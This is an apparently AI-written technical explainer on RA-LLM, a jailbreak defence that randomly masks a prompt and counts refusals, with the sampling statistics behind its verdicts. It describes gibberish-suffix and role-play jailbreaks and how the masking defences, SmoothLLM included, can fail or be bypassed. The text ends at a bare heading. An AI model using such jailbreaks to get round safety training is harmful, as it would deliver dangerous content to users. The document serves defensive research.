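# Estimating by random masking how often a language model would refuse a prompt: samples, error and verdicts

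## The alignment check, the random masks and the probability to be estimated

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Before releasing a chatbot, its developer usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, so that a plain request for bomb-making instructions draws a reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". A jailbreak prompt is a prompt that a person has written, or a search program has optimised, to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreak prompts place the request inside a role-play story, and others add a string of gibberish to the end of it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack of the second kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), whose 20-token suffixes reached success rates of up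 to 84% on models such as GPT-3.5.

The gibberish is also brittle. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes aimed at two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, could bring the attack's success rate below 1%. The harmful request itself usually remains clear with a word or two missing. Random masking uses this difference as a defence. It deletes random parts of the prompt many times, counts how often the model refuses the results, and rejects the request if the count is high.

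Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) proposed the version most relevant here, the Robustly Aligned LLM (RA-LLM), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*. The peer-reviewed version appeared under the same title at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2024). RA-LLM needs no retraining or separate harm detector, but it does need a model that would refuse the bare request, because the model's own refusals are the only evidence it collects.

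### What the alignment check detects

RA-LLM relies on the alignment check, a test of a single response. The check returns Fail when the response looks like a refusal and Pass otherwise. The name "Fail" can mislead, because a model that refuses may be behaving as its developer intended. The check treats the refusal as evidence that the request is harmful. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later masking defence and gives the two outcomes the plainer names Refusal and Compliance.

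In practice the check is a string comparison. Cao and colleagues noticed that refusals tend to open in the same few ways ("I can not", "I'm sorry"), so they compiled a list of such openings, and the check returns Fail if any of them appears in the response. Repeated testing is practical because refusals usually come at the start, so the model only has to generate about ten tokens per test. Full answers in their experiments averaged 275 tokens.

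It also makes the check shallow, because a response that begins "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question" can get a Fail just as a refusal on moral grounds does. Cao and colleagues give the example of "Do you like apples?", which can become "Do you apples?" after random deletion. The model may then say it can't answer, and the check may count this as a refusal.

So a single Fail on a damaged prompt is weak evidence, and RA-LLM does not reject on one. A request has to clear two hurdles:

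1. The model's response to the intact prompt must pass the check.
2. The share of masked versions whose responses fail the check must not exceed a threshold t.

If the request passes both checks, the user receives the response to the intact prompt. The masked versions are used only to reach the verdict, and nobody sees the replies to them. Apart from randomness in the model's own output, the second check can reject a prompt that the model was about to answer, but it cannot produce an answer to one that the model refused. Any errors the masks introduce therefore affect prompts that the model was about to answer.

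### Algorithm 1 on a harmless question

Algorithm 1 in Cao and colleagues' paper has three settings, which default to n = 20 masks, a dropping ratio of p = 0.3 and a threshold of t = 0.2. As a harmless prompt, they use the question "How hard is it to get a PhD degree in computer science?" Its length is L = 13 if each word and the question mark count as one token, though a real tokeniser might well split "PhD" in two.

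The algorithm first sends the whole question to the model. The response opens with "Earning a PhD in computer science", which contains no refusal phrase, so the check returns Pass. If it had returned Fail, the algorithm would have rejected the request without drawing any masks.

Next the algorithm draws a mask, a random choice of which tokens to keep. Thirty percent of 13 is 3.9, which rounds to four, so the mask removes four tokens and leaves the other nine in their original order. One such mask leaves "How hard is to get PhD in computer science". The model writes the first ten tokens of a response to this shortened prompt, and the algorithm runs the check on them and records a 1 for Fail or a 0 for Pass. In Cao and colleagues' illustration, one masked version of the question gets a reply about "a degree in computer science or a related" field and another gets a reply about getting "a PhD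 in science". Presumably the masks had removed "PhD" in one case and "computer" in the other. The answers vary with the missing words, but none is a refusal, so all count as Pass.

The algorithm repeats this 20 times with a fresh mask each time. Suppose one mask leaves "How is it to get a degree in?" and the model apologises for not knowing which subject the user means. That is one Fail in 20, a share of 0.05. This does not exceed the threshold of 0.2, so the algorithm returns the original answer.

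A jailbreak prompt should give a different result. The same illustration includes a bomb-making question with a gibberish suffix, which the undefended model answers. Of three masked versions, the model refuses two and answers one. Three masks are too few for a reliable estimate, but if the same proportion held over all 20, about two thirds would be Fails and the algorithm would reject the request by a wide margin.

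Cao and colleagues considered setting t close to zero, so that a single Fail would be enough to reject the request. They decided against it because the deletion itself can cause an apology, as in the apples question. The small positive threshold allows for a few of these accidental Fails.

Algorithm 1 rejects a prompt when the share of Fails is strictly greater than t. With the defaults of 20 samples and t = 0.2, rejection takes five Fails, because 4 out of 20 is exactly 0.2. In their appendix on running time, however, Cao and colleagues describe an early-exit rule that rejects after four Fails. Only the early-exit rule therefore rejects a prompt with exactly four. Since the share can take only 21 values (0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1), a difference of one Fail is not negligible, and anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two rules.

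The algorithm can also stop early and let the answer through if the first 17 masks produce no Fail, because the remaining three cannot bring the total to four. Stopping early never changes the verdict that the full 20 masks would have given under the same rule. But the run ends without a proper estimate, since the share of Fails over all 20 masks is hard to infer from, for example, four Fails in the first six.

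### The exact probability and its estimate

Behind the count of Fails stands a fixed number that the algorithm never sees. Write k = (1 − p)L for the number of tokens that each mask keeps, rounded to a whole number, and C(L, k) for the number of ways to choose k tokens out of L. For a mask r, let q(r) be the probability that the model's response to the masked prompt fails the alignment check. If the model always gives the same response to the same text, q(r) is simply 1 or 0. The failure probability is the average over all masks:

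θ = [ sum of q(r) over all masks r that keep k tokens ] / C(L, k)

Every mask has the same weight, 1/C(L, k). In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) give the same kind of average for a family of methods, going back to the 1990s, that feed random subsets of an input to a model and combine the results. They include RA-LLM and SmoothLLM in this family, along with earlier text and image classifiers that use masking to obtain provable guarantees.

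The estimate replaces the average over all masks with an average over n random ones:

θ̂ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is 1 if the response under the i-th mask failed the check and 0 if it passed. This is Monte Carlo sampling, the standard way to approximate an average with too many terms to add up. Pollsters do much the same when they question a thousand voters in place of an electorate.

In the description by Cao and colleagues, "without replacement" applies only to the tokens within one mask, so each mask removes four different tokens. The masks are independent of one another, so the same mask can turn up more than once. The 13-token question has 715 possible masks, and 20 draws contain at least one repeat a little under a quarter of the time.

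θ belongs to one prompt, one model, one alignment check and one dropping ratio, and a change in any of them gives a different θ. It is also not the probability that the request is harmful, although a high value is supposed to be a sign of harm. A harmless question that becomes unintelligible when a third of it disappears can have a high θ, and a harmful request that the model never learned to refuse can have a θ of zero.

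Cao and colleagues define their robust check with the exact probability, rejecting a prompt if θ > t. In practice, the program rejects it if θ̂ > t, so the two rules can disagree about the same prompt. For example, if θ = 0.15, the exact rule lets the prompt through, but 20 random masks may yield five Fails, giving θ̂ = 0.25 and a rejection. The typical gap between θ̂ and θ depends on n and θ, not on how many masks exist.

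### Why nobody computes θ directly

The number of masks grows very quickly with the length of the prompt. Cao and colleagues call evaluating every mask computationally intractable, and Cheng and colleagues also sample masks because they cannot evaluate them all. Neither paper estimates how long a full evaluation would take, but Cao and colleagues report timings that allow a rough estimate. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, 20 full trials added an average of 9.26 seconds per prompt, or about 0.46 seconds per trial. Multiplying the time per trial by the number of masks gives the following estimates for p = 0.3, with the number of dropped tokens rounded to the nearest whole number.

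| Prompt length L | Tokens dropped | Possible masks | Time to try each mask once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 120 | 56 seconds |
| 13 | 4 | 715 | 5.5 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 38,760 | 5 hours |
| 23 | 7 | 245,157 | over 31 hours |
| 50 | 15 | about 2.3 × 10¹² | about 33,000 years |
| 100 | 30 | about 2.9 × 10²⁵ | about 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

The 23-token row is the most relevant, because the average input in the cost calculation by Cao and colleagues was 22.58 tokens long. A chatbot can't compute for more than a day before deciding whether to answer one short question. A hundred such cards working in parallel would cut the time to about 19 minutes, which is still far too slow. No amount of hardware would make the computation practical for 100 tokens, and role-play jailbreak prompts often run to several hundred.

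A very short prompt has few enough masks to try them all. A 10-token prompt has only 120, and if the model's output is deterministic, running every one gives θ with no sampling error. If the model picks its words partly at random, q(r) may lie between 0 and 1, but one run per mask gives only a 0 or a 1, so some sampling error remains even after trying every mask. Trying them all is probably more useful to a researcher who wants to check how well θ̂ tracks θ than to an operator, because it takes six times as many runs as the default 20 masks.

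At the GPT-4 prices that Cao and colleagues used, running all twenty masked trials costs about 1.25 times as much as answering the prompt, on top of the cost of the answer itself. The added delay is proportionally smaller because each trial stops after ten tokens. With early exit, the defence added an average of 3.93 seconds on Vicuna, where a normal response took 20.97 seconds. But that average comes from 150 attack prompts, which tend to collect their Fails early. A harmless question with no Fails has to go through 17 masks before the algorithm can stop. At 0.46 seconds each, that takes nearly 8 seconds, so ordinary users wait longer than attackers.

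### Two close relatives

Two other defences from the same months of 2023 closely resemble RA-LLM. SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, takes a majority vote on whether the responses amount to jailbreaks, and returns a response that agrees with the majority. Erase-and-check, by Kumar and colleagues, erases tokens in every way that a fixed scheme allows, runs a safety filter on each resulting text and on the intact prompt, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

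Unlike RA-LLM, SmoothLLM gives the user a response to a damaged copy of the prompt, so it can answer a request that the model would have refused in its original form. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, found that successful attacks on Phi-4-14b rose from 24 to 38 out of 100 with SmoothLLM switched on. RA-LLM prevents this by first checking the original prompt and rejecting it if the model refuses.

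Erase-and-check has nothing to estimate, because it checks every erasure in its family. A small family needs few checks. To guard against a suffix of up to 20 tokens, for example, the method only has to erase up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time. When the added tokens may sit anywhere in the prompt, the count grows rapidly, much as it does for θ, and erasing up to seven tokens from a 23-token prompt produces 390,656 texts to check. Kumar and colleagues therefore also offer a randomised variant, RandEC, that checks only a random subset of the erasures. It still rejects a prompt on a single flag, which in RA-LLM's terms is a threshold of t = 0. This threshold is more reasonable for RandEC than it would have been for RA-LLM, because Kumar and colleagues could train their filter on erased fragments of harmless prompts to let them pass.

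## Statistical theory: how precise the estimate is for a given number of masks

Cao and colleagues prove that RA-LLM rejects certain attacked prompts if the number of masks it draws, n, is "sufficiently large". The theorem does not specify how large, and they do not derive their default of 20 from a target precision. Elementary sampling theory shows how far θ̂ is likely to fall from θ for any n.

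### Why the estimate is right on average

Every mask is equally likely, so the chance of a Fail in a single trial is θ, the average of q(r) over all masks. Each sᵢ therefore equals 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, and its expected value is θ. The average of n such values also has expected value θ for any n, which makes it an unbiased estimate of θ. The estimate from one run may be well above or below θ, but the average over many runs approaches θ.

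If the trials are also independent, the number of Fails, S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ, behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. Its distribution is the binomial:

P(S = j) = C(n, j) θʲ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʲ

This holds even if the model's output is partly random, as long as each mask gets one response and the randomness is independent across responses.

The spread follows in two lines. Since sᵢ is either 0 or 1, its square equals itself, so its variance is θ − θ², or θ(1 − θ). Variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing the total by n divides its variance by n², which leaves:

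Var(θ̂) = θ(1 − θ) / n

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error. For θ = 0.2 and the default n = 20, the variance is 0.16/20 = 0.008 and the standard error is about 0.09. The expected number of Fails is four, and the actual number typically differs from it by 1.8. The binomial formula gives a 22% chance of exactly four Fails and an 84% chance of between two and six. In roughly one run out of six, θ̂ therefore falls below 0.1 or above 0.3.

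| True θ | Standard error, n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

Halving the error takes four times as many masks. The prompt length L does not appear in the formula, so 20 masks estimate θ equally well for a 13-token question and a 100-token prompt with the same θ.

Researchers use the same formula to put error bars on benchmark scores. To justify it, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) has to assume that the benchmark's questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population of questions. Random masking doesn't require this assumption, because the full list of masks exists and the algorithm draws from it at random.

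### How many masks for a given margin

Suppose an operator wants θ̂ to lie within a margin ε of θ in at least 95% of runs. There is more than one way to calculate n, the number of masks needed, and the answers differ by a factor of three.

Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, puts a ceiling on the chance of a miss for every θ and every n:

P(|θ̂ − θ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

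The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive λ, the probability that S exceeds nθ by at least nε is at most the expected value of exp(λ(S − nθ)) divided by exp(λnε). Because the sᵢ are independent, that expected value is a product of n factors. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) because each sᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 4ε then gives the bound exp(−2nε²). The factor of 2 in front accounts for errors in both directions.

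Setting the ceiling equal to the tolerated miss rate δ and solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 40, about 3.689. A margin of ±0.10 requires 185 masks (3.689/0.02 = 184.4, rounded up), and a margin of ±0.05 requires 738 (3.689/0.005 = 737.8, rounded up).

The normal approximation uses the fact that the binomial distribution looks more and more like a bell curve as n grows. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so:

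n ≥ 1.96² θ(1 − θ) / ε²

At θ = 0.2, the formula gives 62 masks for ±0.10 and 246 for ±0.05, rounded up. The formula requires θ, which the operator doesn't know. Substituting the threshold t is sensible because precision matters most for prompts whose θ is close to t. The cautious choice is 0.5, where the variance is greatest.

The times below again assume 0.46 seconds per trial.

| Method | Masks for ±0.10 | Time | Masks for ±0.05 | Time |
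|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, θ = 0.2 | 62 | 29 seconds | 246 | 1.9 minutes |
| Normal approximation, θ = 0.5 | 97 | 45 seconds | 385 | 3.0 minutes |
| Hoeffding's inequality, any θ | 185 | 1.4 minutes | 738 | 5.7 minutes |

Part of the gap between 62 and 185 comes from θ. Hoeffding's inequality also has to hold at θ = 0.5, where θ(1 − θ) is 0.25 instead of 0.16, and this raises n by a factor of 1.56. The remaining factor of 1.92 arises because Hoeffding's bound, 2 exp(−2nε²), is larger than the tail area of a bell curve with variance 0.25/n. The bound falls to 5% at 2.72 standard errors, while the tail area falls to 5% at 1.96. In return for this slack, the bound is guaranteed to hold at any n without an approximation.

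Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra masks than narrowing the margin of error. For a margin of ±0.10, Hoeffding's inequality gives 185 masks at 95% confidence and 265 at 99%, whereas halving the margin quadruples the number. With the default 20 masks, the margin is ±0.30 at 95% confidence.

### What a particular count leaves open

Once a run is over, the operator knows S and can work out which values of θ are compatible with it. Clopper-Pearson limits do this using the binomial distribution without approximation. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) defines the upper limit as the largest θ at which the probability of a count of S or lower is above α, and the lower limit as the smallest θ at which the probability of a count of S or higher is above α. For a two-sided 95% interval, α is 2.5% at each end.

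If four of 20 samples are Fails, the limits for θ are about 0.06 and 0.44. Four or more Fails would turn up in only 2.5% of runs if θ were 0.057, and four or fewer would turn up in only 2.5% if θ were 0.437. The same result could therefore come from a prompt that the model hardly ever refuses under masking or from one that it refuses almost half the time.

Seeing no Fails in 20 masks leaves less uncertainty about θ, but still a good deal. The chance of such a run is (1 − θ)²⁰, which equals 5% when θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.139. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.14, and 20 masks cannot establish a lower limit at that level. An operator would need 59 masks without a Fail to bring the limit below 0.05. For runs without a Fail, the limit is close to 3/n, so it shrinks like 1/n rather than 1/√n. Voráček describes both regimes, with the width of the interval shrinking like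 1/√n when nθ(1 − θ) is large and like 1/n when that quantity is around 1.

By the normal approximation, 62 masks are enough for a margin of ±0.10. With 12 Fails in 60, these limits are 0.11 and 0.32, slightly outside that margin. With 20 Fails in 100, they are 0.13 and 0.29, which is within it.

Many researchers would instead report the normal interval, θ̂ ± 1.96 √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n), which puts the estimate in place of the unknown θ. The Wilson interval is a small repair. It keeps θ inside the square root and collects every θ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from θ̂, which means solving a quadratic equation. Here are the two-sided 95% intervals for some counts out of 20:

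| Fails in 20 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.17 |
| 1 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.24 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.27 to 0.73 |

The normal interval is faulty in the top two rows. With no Fails, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point, which wrongly implies that 20 masks give an exact estimate. With one Fail, the interval includes negative probabilities. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found both faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions.

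This matters for masking because harmless prompts should have θ near zero. If θ = 0.02, two runs in three produce no Fails and give an interval of "0 to 0", which excludes θ. An interval meant to contain θ 95% of the time then contains it about 33% of the time.

Away from the edges the problem is milder, but it shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small evaluations with the true success rate spread evenly between 0 and 1, and with 100 data points the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Coverage also does not improve steadily with sample size. For a true probability of 0.2, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated a coverage of 94.6% at n = 30 and 92.8% at n = 98. The count can only be a whole number, so coverage jumps whenever a small change in n or θ moves one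 possible count into or out of the set whose intervals contain θ.

For the default case of θ = 0.2 and n = 20, adding up the binomial probabilities gives a coverage of 92.1% for the normal interval, 95.6% for Wilson and 97.8% for Clopper-Pearson. The last figure illustrates the usual complaint that Clopper-Pearson limits are wider than necessary. With 20 masks there are only 21 possible intervals, so coverage cannot be exactly 95% at every θ, and Clopper-Pearson makes the intervals wide enough that it never falls below 95%. Voráček shows that a random tie-break can remove the excess width, but the limits then vary even for the same count.

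Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson, or a Bayesian interval that treats all values of θ as equally likely beforehand. For four Fails in 20, the two agree to two decimal places. Brown and colleagues also recommend Wilson for n up to 40, along with a different Bayesian interval, though they note that Wilson's coverage drops sharply at some values of θ very close to 0 and 1. At θ = 0.008 and n = 20, for instance, it is 85%. Wilson is probably the better choice for describing a run, and Clopper-Pearson for any claim that has to hold at every θ. Certificates make claims of that kind and use far larger samples. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 5,000 for each pair of images it certifies.

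The 95% in all these intervals is how often the procedure would produce an interval containing θ over many runs, not the probability that θ for this prompt lies between these two numbers. It holds only if the operator fixed n in advance. An operator who recomputes the limits after each mask and uses them to decide when to stop needs wider limits.

### Fresh masks or repeated responses

An operator limited to 20 model calls could use 20 masks once each or five masks four times each. If the model's output is partly random, comparing these plans requires a variance formula that separates the variation between masks from the variation between responses to the same mask.

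Let π be the probability of a Fail under one randomly drawn mask, so that π is the value of q for that mask and its average over all masks is θ. Let m be the number of masks and let r now stand for the number of responses per mask. For a given mask, the share of Fails among r responses has variance π(1 − π)/r. The masks themselves differ in π, which adds Var(π). Averaging over m independent masks gives:

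Var(θ̂) = Var(π)/m + E[π(1 − π)]/(mr)

where E stands for the average over masks. Miller derives the same split for benchmark questions that a model answers several times. With one response per mask, the two numerators add up to θ(1 − θ) however random the model is, so the simple formula from before still holds.

If the total number of calls, mr, is fixed, the second term is constant and the first shrinks only as m grows. Using a new mask for each call is therefore at least as precise as repeating masks, and strictly more precise unless every mask has the same π.

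For example, suppose half the masks of a prompt have π = 0 and the other half have π = 0.4. Then θ = 0.2, Var(π) = 0.04 and E[π(1 − π)] = 0.12. Twenty masks with one response each give a standard error of 0.089, ten masks with two responses each give 0.100, and five masks with four each give 0.118. If the model is instead deterministic with the same θ, repeated responses to a mask are identical, so the last plan has a standard error of 0.179, the same as five masks with one response each.

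Miller still recommends repeating questions, because a benchmark has a limited number of them. In one of his examples, the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third. Doubling the number of questions would cut it by half. Masks are much more plentiful than benchmark questions, and drawing one takes almost no computation.

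Sampling more than one response per mask could save money if repeat responses were much cheaper than new masks, for example because a provider charged for the masked prompt only once. At the GPT-4 prices that Cao and colleagues used, a 16-token masked prompt costs about $0.0005 and a ten-token reply $0.0006. If the prompt were charged only once, two responses per mask would lower the cost of a given precision in the example above by less than 3%.

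An operator who repeats responses should not treat all mr results as independent. With five masks and four responses per mask, that assumption gives a standard error of 0.089 when the true one is 0.118. To avoid this, the operator can average the responses within each mask and calculate the standard error from how much the m averages vary. Miller found that ignoring such grouping made the standard error on one reading benchmark three times too small.

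Miller advises against reducing noise in benchmarks by setting the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, to zero. Doing so changes the quantity being measured and can simply move variance from the responses to the questions. In the masking example, it could remove the sign of harm entirely. At temperature zero the model always picks the likelier option, so if the choice between refusing and answering depended on a single token, every mask with π = 0.4 would produce an answer, and θ would drop from 0.2 to 0.

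The other idea is more promising but needs a specially trained model. Cao and colleagues suggest training models to open every refusal with a reserved token, so that the system would only need to check the first token. A system with access to the model's probability for that token could record π instead of a 0 or a 1, much as Miller recommends using answer probabilities on multiple-choice tests. This would remove the second term of the variance. In the example, 20 masks would give a standard error of 0.045, as good as 80 masks with one sampled response each. Nobody seems to have built this for RA-LLM.

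### Shared seeds and repeated masks

These formulas assume the trials are independent, and a programming mistake can break that assumption. A random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so a program that resets the seed to the same value before each trial draws the same mask 20 times. If the model is deterministic, all 20 results agree and θ̂ is either 0 or 1. For a randomly chosen seed, the standard error at θ = 0.2 is then 0.4.

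Resetting the seed once per request does less damage. The 20 masks within a run still differ, but every prompt of the same length gets the same 20. Rerunning a prompt therefore gives no new information, and sampling errors across a test set may no longer be independent.

A weaker link between trials can arise if the model samples its words with the same seed under every mask, so that a draw that favours a refusal under one mask tends to favour it under the others. If any two trials have correlation ρ, the variance becomes:

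Var(θ̂) = [θ(1 − θ)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A correlation of just 0.1 between masks makes 20 masks about as informative as seven independent ones. It also keeps the standard error at θ = 0.2 from falling below 0.126, however large n becomes.

Short prompts have few possible masks, so the same mask is often drawn twice by chance. For a 10-token prompt, 20 independent draws contain at least one duplicate 81% of the time. The draws are still independent, so the binomial formulas hold, but if the model is deterministic, the second call adds no information. If the model's output is random and the program reuses the stored response for a duplicate, the results are no longer independent, because the two must agree.

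The program could instead discard duplicates and draw again, so that all n masks are distinct. This is sampling without replacement at the level of whole masks, which Algorithm 1 does not do. Write N for C(L, k), the number of possible masks. For a deterministic model the variance becomes:

Var(θ̂) = [θ(1 − θ)/n] × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The estimate remains unbiased, and the error reaches zero when n = N. If the model's output is random, the extra factor applies only to the variance from differences between masks, and the noise from the responses is unchanged.

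For the 10-token prompt, using distinct masks lowers the standard error at θ = 0.2 from 0.089 to 0.082 with 20 masks and from 0.052 to 0.037 with 60. With 20 masks, the reduction is about 1% for the 13-token question and less than 0.01% at 23 tokens.

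## Calculation: how sampling error turns into wrong verdicts

An operator who only wants a verdict needs θ̂ only to fall on the same side of the threshold t as θ. The closer θ is to t, the smaller the error that can reverse the verdict. If θ = 0.7 and t = 0.2, an estimate of 0.45 is off by 0.25 but still gives the right verdict. If θ = 0.19 with the same threshold, overestimating by 0.02 gives the wrong one.

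### Distance from the threshold

Suppose θ lies below t. The algorithm wrongly rejects the prompt only if θ̂ overshoots θ by more than t − θ, and an undershoot of any size does no harm. Above t it is the other way round. Since only one direction of error matters for any given prompt, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality applies, without the factor of 2:

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−2n(θ − t)²)

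Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated error rate δ and solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(θ − t)²)

For δ = 0.05 the numerator is ln 20, about 2.996. The number of masks needed grows as the inverse square of the gap, so a prompt half as far from the threshold needs four times as many. The table also gives the normal approximation for t = 0.2, which uses the actual variance on each side.

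| Gap between θ and t | Hoeffding, any θ | Normal, θ below 0.2 | Normal, θ above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17 | (impossible) | 8 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 25 | 57 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 138 | 203 |
| 0.02 | 3,745 | 999 | 1,161 |

With t = 0.2, a prompt whose true refusal rate θ is below the threshold can be at most 0.2 away from it, so only prompts that should be rejected can have a gap of 0.3. For the same gap, prompts below the threshold need fewer masks because the variance θ(1 − θ) is smaller there. At 0.46 seconds per trial, 17 masks take 8 seconds and 3,745 take almost half an hour.

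These figures give some idea of how large n must be to count as "sufficiently large" in the theorem by Cao and colleagues. No single n is large enough for every prompt, because θ can be arbitrarily close to t. If θ equals t, the exact rule lets the response through, but the sampled rule rejects the prompt in close to half of all runs, however many masks it draws.

A fixed n wastes samples on prompts far from the threshold. Voráček gives the example of a true probability of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, where 1,000 samples are enough to reduce the chance that the estimate falls below the threshold to about two in a billion. Researchers who certify image classifiers usually draw 100,000 samples.

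### The rejection curve at 20 masks

For the default n = 20, the binomial formula gives the exact probability of a reject verdict at every θ, so bounds are unnecessary. The table shows this probability for both cutoffs in the paper by Cao and colleagues, which are five Fails in Algorithm 1 and four in the early-exit rule.

| True θ | Exact rule (θ > 0.2) | Rejects at 5 or more Fails | Rejects at 4 or more Fails |
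|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | release | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.05 | release | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | release | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | release | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | release | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | reject | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 0.30 | reject | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 0.40 | reject | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | reject | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

With unlimited sampling, the probability of rejection would jump from 0 to 1 at θ = 0.2, but with 20 masks it rises gradually. Under the five-Fail rule, the verdict is wrong more than 5% of the time for any θ between roughly 0.1 and 0.4. For example, the exact rule would reject a prompt with θ = 0.25, but the five-Fail rule accepts it in about two runs out of five.

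The two rules give different verdicts only for runs with exactly four Fails, but such runs are common near the threshold. At θ = 0.1, the four-Fail rule wrongly rejects 13% of prompts and the five-Fail rule 4%. At θ = 0.3, the four-Fail rule wrongly releases 11% and the five-Fail rule 24%. The chance of rejection reaches 50% at about θ = 0.18 under the four-Fail rule and about 0.23 under the five-Fail rule, so their effective thresholds fall on either side of the stated 0.2.

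Reproducing the method from the pseudocode therefore gives a more lenient defence than following the appendix. The appendix's other figure, release after 17 masks without a Fail, fits its cutoff of four Fails, whereas a cutoff of five would allow release after 16. Cao and colleagues may therefore have run the four-Fail rule, though this isn't conclusive.

When each submission gets new random masks, the same prompt can also receive different verdicts.

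### Whole-number thresholds

The same arithmetic affects any comparison between different values of n. A rule of "more than 20%" requires at least 3 Fails out of 10 (30%), 4 out of 15 (27%) or 5 out of 20 (25%).

| Masks | Fails for rejection | θ with an even chance of rejection | Rejection at θ = 0.1 | Rejection at θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
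| 19 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 21 | 0.21 | under 0.001 | 0.98 |

Going from 19 masks to 20 makes the defence worse at catching a prompt with θ = 0.3, because the extra mask raises the required count from four to five. An experimenter who varies n and holds t at 0.2 changes both the effective threshold and the precision, and either could cause a difference in results.

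Rounding inside the computer can also change the verdict when the share of Fails equals the threshold. Cao and colleagues also tried t = 0.35, for which seven Fails out of 20 is an exact tie. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 7/20 equals the stored value of 0.35, so the prompt passes. But if the share is computed as (1/n) times the sum, as in Algorithm 1, 0.05 × 7 gives 0.35000000000000003, which is greater than 0.35, so the prompt fails. For t = 0.2 and four Fails, both calculations happen to give a tie. Stating the rule as a whole number ("reject at five or more of 20") and comparing integers is safer.

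### Stopping when the verdict can no longer change

The early-exit rule stops the algorithm at the fourth Fail, or after 17 masks if there have been no Fails. The algorithm could also stop at the 17th Pass when there have been one, two or three Fails, because the total can then no longer reach four. With one Fail, for example, it could release the prompt after 18 masks.

Stopping at the fourth Fail or the 17th Pass leaves the rejection curve as it was, but the saving depends on θ. Multiplying the expected number of masks by θ gives the expected number of Fails at the moment of stopping, an identity due to the statistician Abraham Wald, and from it the average run length follows:

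| True θ | Average masks before the verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 17.3 |
| 0.1 | 18.1 |
| 0.3 | 12.8 |
| 0.67 | 6.0 |

Nearly all of the saving goes to prompts that the defence rejects, since release takes at least 17 masks.

Stopping early also conflicts with running trials in parallel, because it saves no trials if the operator sends all 20 masked prompts to the model at once. Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CONSOL*, compromise when sampling repeated answers to reasoning problems. At each turn they calculate the smallest number of further samples that could end the run and request that many together. For masking, this would mean running four trials first, since no verdict can come before the fourth, and then at each turn the fewest further trials that could settle the verdict.

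### Stopping when the evidence looks strong enough

Computing an ordinary confidence interval after every mask and stopping as soon as it clears t raises the error rate, because each check is another opportunity for a chance run of Fails to push the interval past t. This is a problem even when a harmless prompt already has 12 Passes in a row and waiting for the 17th seems unnecessary.

A small case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a prompt has θ = 0.2 exactly, and an operator rejects it once the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower limit exceeds 0.2. If the operator looks only once, after 20 masks, rejection takes at least eight Fails, which happens in 3.2% of runs. If the operator looks after every mask, up to the same 20, the prompt is rejected in 11.1% of runs. Fails on the first two masks are enough to reject it, and they occur in 4% of runs. With no limit on the number of masks,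 an operator who looks after every one is certain to reject this prompt eventually. Lee and colleagues give the same warning about a method that recalculates a p-value after each new answer from the model.

#### Wald's test

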